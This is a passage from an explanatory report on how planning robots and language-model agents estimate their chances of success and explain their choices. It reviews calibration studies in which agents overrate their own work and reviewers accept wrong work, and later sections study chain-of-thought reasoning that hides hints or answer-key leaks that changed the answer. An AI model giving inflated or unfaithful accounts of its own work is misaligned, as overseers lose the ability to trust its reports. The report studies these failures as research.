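| High (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

People with little knowledge of machine learning also preferred answers that compared two actions over answers about one action, by 7.88 to 7.25 for the success probabilities. The experts preferred answers about one action.

The trial shows that people want explanations in terms they know. But it compared percentages with Q-values, which were easy to beat because they mean nothing to someone who has never heard of them. Participants also only watched the robots, so they could not find out whether a percentage was right. One explanation gave a robot a 95.8% chance of reaching the table by going left and 89.7% by going right, in a real-world copy of the building. The two routes were mirror images, so nobody could have learned anything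 true about them from that difference. A made-up percentage would probably have been rated just as useful.

### Five sources of doubt

A single percentage doesn't show which part of the system caused a low figure. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) separates the possible causes in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, where "self-confidence" means a set of scores for how well a system's parts suit a task. In an earlier scheme, experts had to assign such scores by hand for every situation. The framework's five factors go back to a 2016 paper by Aitken and colleagues, according to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022).

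| Factor | What it measures | A problem for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the system has the right task | The nurse needs the medicine by noon, but the robot's goal has no deadline |
| Model and data validity | Whether the planning model fits reality | The new badge may not open the door |
| Solver quality | Whether the plan is close to the best one for that model | The planner stopped before it considered the passage |
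| Expected outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet a given standard | Deliveries often fail even on the best route |
| Historical performance | What past attempts at this and similar tasks suggest | Other robots have been getting stuck at the same door |

The 2024 paper gives working formulas for only two of them, solver quality and outcome assessment. For solver quality, the system compares its plan's simulated results with those expected from a slower, more thorough planner. In the test case, a doughnut truck has to reach its customer without meeting a motorcycle gang. The results showed that a planner that is good enough for a small area can be inadequate for a larger one. Looking six to ten moves ahead was enough on a road network with 13 junctions, but with 45 junctions, looking seven or ten moves ahead gave far worse results than looking 25 ahead.

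The factors depend on each other. In one simulation, the truck got the lowest possible outcome score on an easy road network because its planner had stopped before finding a good policy. Someone who saw only that score would have blamed the roads. A good outcome score can be just as misleading if the model is wrong, as with the robot's badge. Israelsen and colleagues suggest showing all five factors, or giving the lowest as a summary. For the robot, the lowest score would be the one for its model, and the 95% doesn't reflect that doubt.

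### Two plans that both succeed 80% of the time

The planner already computes an expected value, but Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons for not using it in outcome assessment. The expected value is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the results vary or how bad the worst ones are, and good results can cancel out bad ones. Its units are also arbitrary. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the policy stays the same but its expected value is ten times larger, so a user can't tell from the value whether the plan is good enough.

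They instead compare each possible result *z* with a threshold *z*\*, the worst result the user would accept. *U* is the average amount by which results beat the threshold, and *L* is the average amount by which they fall short:

*U* = Σ (*z* − *z*\*) *p*(*z*), over results above *z*\*

*L* = Σ (*z*\* − *z*) *p*(*z*), over results below *z*\*

score = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The score runs from −1, when every result falls short, to 1, when none does. At 0, the gains and the shortfalls balance. (The full formula has a further setting for how steeply the score changes, which is 1 here.)

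A nurse who needs medicine within 30 minutes might have to choose between two plans. Both deliver it in 10 minutes on 80% of trips. When plan A fails, a colleague fetches the medicine and it arrives after 40 minutes. When plan B fails, the dose is spoilt, and a new one arrives after 150 minutes.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the deadline | 80% | 80% |
| Time to spare when it succeeds | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
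| Lateness when it fails | 10 minutes | 120 minutes |
| *U* | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| *L* | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 120 = 24 |
| Score | 14/18 = 0.78 | −8/40 = −0.20 |

Both plans have the same success probability, but their scores differ sharply. The average time can also mislead. Plan A takes 16 minutes on average, but a plan that always took exactly 16 minutes would have the same average, never miss the deadline, and have a score of 1.

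The score depends only on the ratio of *U* to *L*, so a plan with two minutes to spare on 80% of trips and one minute of lateness on the rest would also score 0.78. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish small stakes from large ones. A nurse could also easily mistake 0.78 for a 78% chance of success. A simpler version ignores the size of gains and losses, but it gives both plans 0.6, the 80% chance of being on time minus the 20% chance of being late. For her decision, "80% on time, otherwise two hours late" is clearer than either score.

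A score also means little without its threshold, *Z*\*, which is the standard of success. The same plan can look good or bad depending on who sets that threshold. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) turned scores into phrases such as "good confidence" but fixed the threshold at zero reward for every participant, whereas an actual user would choose it.

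A high score also doesn't show that the forecast is right. The score is based on results that usually come from the system's own simulations, so an error in the model affects both the forecast and the score. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to people who are too unskilled at a task to notice how badly they do it. To check the forecasts, someone has to compare them with what happened, which is how researchers measure calibration.

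### Noticing that an estimate is out of date

An estimate made before the trip can become outdated along the way. The robot could recalculate it at every step, but this may take too much computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the robot recalculate only when it observes something that was improbable under its model.

Their measure of this is the surprise index. For an observation *e*, it adds up the probabilities of everything less probable than *e*:

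SI(*e*) = Σ *p*(*x*), over all *x* with *p*(*x*) < *p*(*e*)

A low index means a surprising observation. The hospital robot's model might give these probabilities for the number of trolleys in the passage:

| Trolleys | Probability | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.30 |
| One | 20% | 0.10 |
| Two | 7% | 0.03 |
| Three or more | 3% | 0 |

Conlon and colleagues set the trigger at 0.05, so one trolley would change nothing and two would prompt a new estimate. The method works as follows:

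1. Before the trip, the robot simulates the task many times, reports its confidence and stores what it expects to observe at each step.
2. During the trip, it compares each observation with the stored predictions.
3. If the surprise index falls to the trigger level, it simulates the rest of the task from its present position, using what it now knows.
4. It reports the new confidence and stores the new predictions.

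The test used a simulated robot that could deliver cargo to any of three places on a grid with craters and patches of dust. One version of the robot picked a destination at random. Another picked the destination with the highest confidence at the start and kept to it. The third could change its destination after a surprise. Each version made 100 attempts with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge.

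With fixed obstacles, both robots that used confidence estimates made significantly more deliveries than the one that chose at random, and neither did better than the other. When the obstacles moved, the robot that updated its estimate made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In a separate test, confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them. An operator can thus also learn from a new estimate that a task has become easier and that the robot needs less supervision.

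The test suited the method because the robot watched for craters and dust, exactly the things that could make it fail, and its model was otherwise a copy of the simulated world. The test also didn't compare this robot with one that recalculated at regular intervals, so the results show that updating helps, but not that it helps to wait for a surprise before updating.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) score a robot's model by the lowest surprise index among the quantities the robot monitors. This provides a formula for one of the factors that Israelsen and colleagues had left without one. They tested the method on real and simulated robots. As printed, their confidence formula omits a logarithm, so its result can't fall below 0.5 and a robot using it could never report "bad" or "very bad" confidence.

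Even a correct model produces false alarms. For a continuous quantity such as position, the index falls below 0.05 in 5% of checks by chance. Over 20 independent checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. A false alarm mostly wastes computation, because the new estimate will be about the same as the old one. Raising the trigger level causes more false alarms, while lowering it makes the robot slower to notice a real change.

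The robot also can't detect a problem until it encounters it. A dead badge looks the same as a working one until the robot holds it up to the passage door, four minutes into the trip. If the pharmacy had a badge reader, the robot could test the badge there and give the nurse a better estimate before setting off for the door.

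## How well language-model agents predict their own failures

The hospital robot works out its chance of success from a planning model or a record of past trips. A language-model agent often has neither, so people ask it to estimate its chance of success as a number. Researchers have compared thousands of these estimates with what happened. Most of the tests involve programming, where automatic checks can show whether the agent's work was right.

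### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that plans given 80% succeed 80% of the time. They discriminate if the plans that succeed get higher forecasts than the plans that fail. An agent can do either without the other. Suppose three agents make forecasts for the same five tasks, two of which succeed:

| Task | Result | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
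|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 90% | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | Failure | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 3 | Success | 70% | 40% | 99% |
| 4 | Failure | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 5 | Failure | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Brier score | | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated because it forecasts a 40% chance of success for every task, and 40% of the tasks succeed. But its forecasts don't show which tasks will fail. Agent C is far too confident, but its forecasts for both successes are higher than those for all three failures. A user who has learned that agent C fails when it forecasts 90% can therefore predict every result.

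The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. For agent A it is

(0.1² + 0.8² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.5²) / 5 = 0.27

This score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is *p* and the agent forecasts *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. But the score combines calibration and discrimination, so Agent B has the best score of the three even though its forecasts are useless for choosing between tasks.

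AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Two successes and three failures make six pairs, and Agent A gave the success a higher forecast in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

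Researchers often measure calibration alone with the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each band. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. Five forecasts are far too few for this measure. A cruder measure, overconfidence, is the average forecast minus the overall success rate.

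Real systems can behave like agent B. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) derived forecasts of success on command-line tasks from the probabilities that a small coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, gave to the words it wrote. The calibration error was only 0.6 percentage points, but the AUROC was 0.48, close to chance. The forecasts gave little information beyond the model's overall success rate of 22.5%.

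### Before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts at three points when a programmer might want one: before handing over a task, while the agent is working, and when it submits the result. The study tested three models from around the end of 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A separate session of the same model made the forecasts. It could read the code but not run it, so it could not see the test results.

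| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The forecasts were far too high at both points. GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate was 35%, and always forecasting 35% would have given a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better). The model's own forecasts after the work scored 0.40. Always forecasting the true success rate would have scored 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while their own forecasts after the work scored 0.65 and 0.36, respectively.

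Oddly, the AUROC was slightly higher for forecasts made before the work, when the forecasting model hadn't seen a solution. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution makes the model give less weight to the task's difficulty. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. After seeing the finished code, which looked sensible, it estimated 82%, but the code failed.

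That example fits the explanation, but the differences in AUROC were not statistically significant. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The safer conclusion is that seeing the solution helped much less than one would expect.

Claude's average forecast of success fell as the work went on, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The forecasts fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed, so the growing doubt was not a useful sign of failure. Between the halfway and three-quarter points, the average must have matched the true success rate of 27%, but Claude was no better then at telling which attempts would fail.

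Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend. They gave 499 easier software tasks to ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked each model after every tool call to forecast whether it would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering made no better forecasts than the others.

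The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers asked for forecasts. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate session to look for signs of confusion in another session's unfinished attempt. The models and tasks also differed. Whatever the explanation, a user shouldn't rely much on a forecast's rise or fall during the work. Still, for four of the ten models in the Barkan study, forecasts made after the work had a significantly higher AUROC than those made at the start.

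### Asking for bugs first

Kaddour and colleagues also told the forecaster to search for bugs before giving a number. This lowered the average forecast made after the work by 12 to 15 points. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The search also raised the cost from 23 to 52 cents per task.

Lowering forecasts that are too high is bound to make them look better calibrated, so the researchers checked whether the bug search had found anything. For GPT-5.2-Codex it apparently had not. When the researchers split the tasks into successes and failures, forecasts had fallen by nearly the same amount in both groups, 11 points in one and 12 in the other. Rescaling the original forecasts to fit the results reduced the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than the bug search did. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so most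 of the rescaled forecasts were probably close to 35%, much like agent B's.

The search may have given the other two models real information. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. The difference between failures and successes was not statistically significant for either model.

Asking several models didn't help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When they searched for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those predictions were right. Models from different companies can therefore agree simply because they are all too optimistic.

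### Acting on the forecasts

An agent might state inflated numbers and still behave sensibly, for example if it treats its own "80%" as a coin toss. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models contracts for short Python tasks. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected profit is

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = (2*p* − 1) dollars

so a model that wants to maximise its average profit should accept a contract only if *p* is above 50%. Each model got nine contracts in a row, in 512 different sequences. Half of the tasks were ones it could solve, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average.

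The models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its forecast chance of success was above a threshold and declined them when it was below. The threshold could depend on how much the model had earned so far, and it showed some aversion to risk, as people's usually do. The models earned less than they could have because their forecasts were too high. For example, if a contract gains $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, a model that forecasts a 75% chance of success will expect to gain 50 cents on average. If the true chance is 45%, it will lose 10 cents on average.

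The stated numbers also predict what the models will do, which suggests that the numbers are meaningful. This doesn't show that the numbers cause the decisions, because the models gave both in the same reply.

The models could see the results of their earlier contracts and were instructed to treat a failure as a sign of overconfidence. Some learned from this. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models that learned mainly became more cautious. Their AUROC improved only slightly, and every model still forecast success on more than half of the tasks after failing on half of them.

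These models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for the contracts so that no model could solve a task before deciding whether to accept it. A model that can reason before deciding may choose better.

### Results for newer models

The most detailed test of recent models is a robotics study, *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It had eight models in use in November 2026 control a simulated household robot through 100 tasks, from waving to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. About half of the runs included a deliberate mishap, such as an object slipping out of the robot's hand. Before starting, the model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that this list would be exactly right. A model could therefore give a high probability while predicting failure, although most forecasts predicted complete success.

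| Model | Calibration error before the work, in points | After rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 8 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 | 8 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26 | 13 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49 | 7 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55 | 13 | 0.81 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 40 | 10 | 0.77 |

DeepSeek had the worst calibration but the second-best discrimination. GPT-6.1 Terra had by far the best calibration but the second-worst discrimination. All eight models discriminated better than the three in the Kaddour study, though this may be partly because the tasks varied so much in difficulty. Likely failures are easier to identify among tasks as different as waving and cleaning than among hard software problems.

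The models' forecasts became more accurate as the task progressed, but misreading the scene could make them less accurate. In one run, the robot dropped a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. Its hand was empty, so the model inferred that the robot had eaten the bread, even though the bread was in plain view on the floor. False reports of progress like this one raised the models' confidence in the final result, but true reports raised it more, so the forecasts were still somewhat informative.

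Results for recent models on software tasks are mixed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and then estimate their own score out of 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes estimating a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points, but its actual scores in these tests averaged about 97, so it had little room to overrate itself. It could still greatly overrate bad work. On one large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5 respectively.

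Smaller models tend to be worse at predicting their own failures. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their chances of success before they attempted command-line tasks. On the easier of two sets, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and two models small enough to run on a personal computer were overconfident by 22 and 38. All three were slightly more overconfident on the harder set. For one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

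Confidence in a single answer can be more accurate. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 test of agents that look up answers to questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and right about 82% of the time. In the same test, when the evidence was easy to find and Claude Fable 5 was at least 90% confident, its average confidence was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. When its confidence was between 80% and 89%, it was right on only 13 of 20 answers.

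Stricter models are not necessarily better judges. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had models accept or reject finished work:

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

GPT-6 Astra accepted wrong work least often, but it rejected correct work almost as often as it rejected wrong work. Subtracting both error rates from 100% shows how well a model tells correct work from wrong, with guessing scoring zero. Using the unrounded rates, Astra scores about 1 point, Fable 5 about 6 and Opus 5.5 about 15. A yes-or-no verdict is less precise than a forecast, but the result is similar to that of the bug search, where GPT-5.2-Codex was more pessimistic but no better at telling good work from bad.

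### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to fix the problem by rewarding accurate forecasts. The main agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The training worked like this:

1. The agent attempts each task six times. At every step it chooses an action and states its confidence, *c*, that the whole attempt will succeed.
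2. When an attempt ends, its result, *Y*, becomes the label for all its steps, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², so the agent gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of success.
4. The training makes actions and forecasts more likely if they earned more than the average for that task.

In practice the reward also included small terms for using the right format and for not bunching the forecasts at the extremes.

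Across four versions of this training, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent still solved about 20% of the tasks, but its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agent learning that it usually fails. An agent that always reported the same low confidence would have been as well calibrated.

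Training did make the agent better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% came from successful attempts before training, compared with 56% to 66% afterwards.

Across all steps, though, a program that only counted steps, lowering its forecast by the same amount each time, predicted outcomes better than the agent's stated confidence. Its AUROC on the untrained agent's attempts was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own confidence, and it matched or beat every trained version. Counting works because attempts that succeed tend to end early, so most late steps belong to attempts that fail. Counting can't separate successes from failures at the start, when every attempt has taken the same number of steps, and its AUROC over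 the first three steps was 0.50. The trained forecasts are useful in these early steps, when a user can still save time by stopping the agent or taking over.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to test whether the agent had learned to recognise hard tasks or bad attempts. In the household simulation, training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell these attempts apart, but the agent had learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail. In one check, an untrained agent that always took its most likely action gave a 50% chance of success at the first step on all 64 tasks, whereas the trained agents' first forecasts varied with the task. In a second text-based game, comparisons within a task improved during the early steps, but the AUROC was still only 0.51.

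Success can also be predicted without asking the agent. Mammen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict it from the activations inside three small coding models, which are the numbers a network computes as it works. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for forecasts based on word probabilities. They didn't compare it with the models' stated confidence. The method needs access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial agents don't have, and past attempts with known results.

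### Using a number that is too high

A user with a record of an agent's past forecasts can rescale them. The simplest way is to look up what happened the last fifty times the agent said 90%. If records are scarce, a formula can smooth them. Yang and colleagues used

rescaled log-odds = *a* × (stated log-odds) + *b*

where the log-odds of a probability *q* are ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), and past results determine *a* and *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.6, a stated 90% becomes 65%, 70% becomes 32% and 50% becomes 17%. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same and so does the AUROC. Rescaling therefore can't help an agent that gives successes and failures the same number.

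Rescaling an agent's confidence can change whether a user should check its work. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches any failure, while an undetected failure wastes 60 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 10/60, or about 17%. If the agent predicts a 90% chance of success, the implied chance of failure is 10%, so the user would skip the check. Rescaling raises the estimated chance of failure to 35%, so the user should check.

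A correction fits only the model and type of task it came from. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's results, Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its work, so a correction based on it would lower the scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, so after an upgrade the scores would need to be raised instead. Users also need more records than they may expect, because successes can be rare. In the Kaddour study, Gemini succeeded on only 22 of 100 tasks.

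Without a record, a user can still rank tasks by the agent's forecasts and check the lowest ones first. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend using rescaled confidence as a relative warning sign that triggers another check or a request for human help. The ranking is useful at an AUROC of 0.8, where a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure four times out of five. At 0.55, it is little better than chance. Ranking also requires forecasts that differ, and Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so most of them must have been nearly the same.

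Using these forecasts to choose between two plans for the same task is riskier. An AUROC measured across a mixture of tasks may mostly reflect which tasks are easy, and Hathidara's agent remained poor at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. If a nurse asks a language-model agent to rate the passage and the corridor, a forecast of 85% for one and 80% for the other is no reason to prefer the first unless someone has tested the agent on such choices.

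If an agent's forecasts barely distinguish its successes from its failures, the user should ignore them and rely on its past success rate on similar tasks. It may be more useful to ask the agent what could be wrong with the work. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a fix to a library catalogue was supposed to make a missing identifier appear in search results. In an ordinary review, the model estimated an 85% chance that the fix was correct. When asked to look for bugs, it estimated 25% and pointed to another function that would still leave the identifier out. A programmer can check that function directly, but would need dozens of results to learn how reliable the model's 25% estimates are.

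## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A programmer can check a suspected bug against the code without knowing how the agent came to suspect it. A nurse who asks why the robot took the passage may want more than a claim she can check, because she also wants to know what actually led to the choice. An explanation can be correct in three senses:

- It is valid if it follows from the planning model.
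- It is faithful if it reports what produced the plan.
- It is true if it fits the real hospital.

The hospital robot's explanation can fail in any one of these senses while passing in the other two.

| Explanation | What happened | Valid | Faithful | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I need the badge because the passage door is locked." | The planner used its record of a locked door, but a porter has left the door open | Yes | Yes | No |
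| "I took the passage because it costs 13 minutes on average and the corridor 18." | The planner stopped at the first plan it found, and another program compared the routes afterwards | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I avoided the corridor because builders are working there." | A language model read a notice and overruled the planner, whose model contains no builders | No | Yes | Yes |

### What a planner's explanation leaves out

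The causal links that justify a step, such as the link from the badge to the locked door, come from the finished plan and the planning model. Anyone who has both can check the links in the same way, whether the planner searched forwards from the pharmacy, searched backwards from the ward or copied the plan from a library. Chakraborti and colleagues note in their survey that, given the model, people can evaluate a plan's properties independently of the method that found it. A claim that the plan is optimal takes more work to check, because another program has to solve the problem again, but that check doesn't require a record of the original search either.

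So a planner's explanation usually says nothing about the search, and only people who develop planning algorithms lose anything by that.

Learned policies are harder to explain this way because Q-values alone don't show what outcomes a system expected. Language-model agents raise a further problem because they write their reasons as text, and those may not be the real reasons.

### Reasons written as text

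Many language models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some agents also write a justification afterwards. In both cases, the text may seem to explain the choice when something else caused it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Suppose an agent writes, "The corridor fails on 20% of trips and the passage on 5%, so I will take the passage."

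- Causal relevance: each step affects the answer. If researchers change the 20% in the text to 2% and the agent still picks the passage, that step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning and not from something else, such as a remark in the request that the head nurse prefers the passage.
- Completeness: the text includes every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
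- Soundness: the steps follow the rules of good reasoning.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. It seems better to treat soundness as part of validity, because an agent that multiplies wrongly and reports its wrong multiplication has faithfully explained a bad choice.

### Planting a cause and looking for it

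Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so many introduce a known cause. In Anthropic's 2025 test, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times for the five hints made of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

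| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 70%, and rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Model size explained very little of this variation. The low rates for the professor and the earlier conversation matter for planning agents because users often mention what an expert thinks or what the agent proposed last time.

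Young's acknowledgement rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models improved. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates also depend on the judge, as a different automatic procedure applied to the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 83%.

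Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answers separately. On average, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so they may have had no cue to give reasons there. Either way, someone who sees only an agent's final message won't see a hint that is mentioned only in the reasoning.

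### Omission or misreport

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete rather than false. A short text can't include everything that influenced a large network. They reason that if a model omits a hint only for lack of room, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts at the same question.

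They tested this by having three small models answer each question 128 times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in the question's data or in visual markers. The objection therefore holds for some hints and some models.

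It also offers limited reassurance to users, who normally read only one explanation. If every attempt were equally likely to mention the hint, a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would mean about a 13% chance in any single attempt.

Their other evidence is more persuasive. They took reasoning that omitted a hint and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. In those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. A nurse could learn from such an explanation part of what led to the answer, but not that the remark about the head nurse had influenced it.

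Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model may answer yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model leaned towards "yes" before it had any argument.

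### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether the text matters seems to depend on whether the model needs it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from partway through its reasoning:

1. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the network's activations (its internal numbers).
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off and make the model answer at once.
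3. Another language model reads the text so far and reports whether it has reached an answer.

On questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods predicted the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B well from the start, long before the text revealed them. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's text lagged behind its computation even on hard questions.

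Boppana and colleagues call the lagging text performative because it reads like deliberation even though the model has already settled on an answer. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. But not all of the text was performative. Passages of backtracking or sudden realization appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe also showed a large shift.

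Choosing between the robot's two routes is easy for a modern language model, so it may choose the passage immediately and then write three paragraphs comparing it with the corridor. The model is more likely to need written steps to schedule thirty deliveries, so the reasons it gives are more likely to have influenced the schedule.

Tests that delete single steps also found that much of the text was unnecessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on mathematics and on judging the sentiment of a text. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. In models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, a larger share of the steps was necessary. These figures may understate how much models use the text, because networks often have several ways to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues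 describe a test in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have used the step when it was present and recalled the answer from memory only after it was deleted.

### Correct plans with invalid reasoning

Ordinary language is too vague for a program to check every step of a model's reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example included a maze, a record of how a standard algorithm called A\* had searched it, and the correct path.

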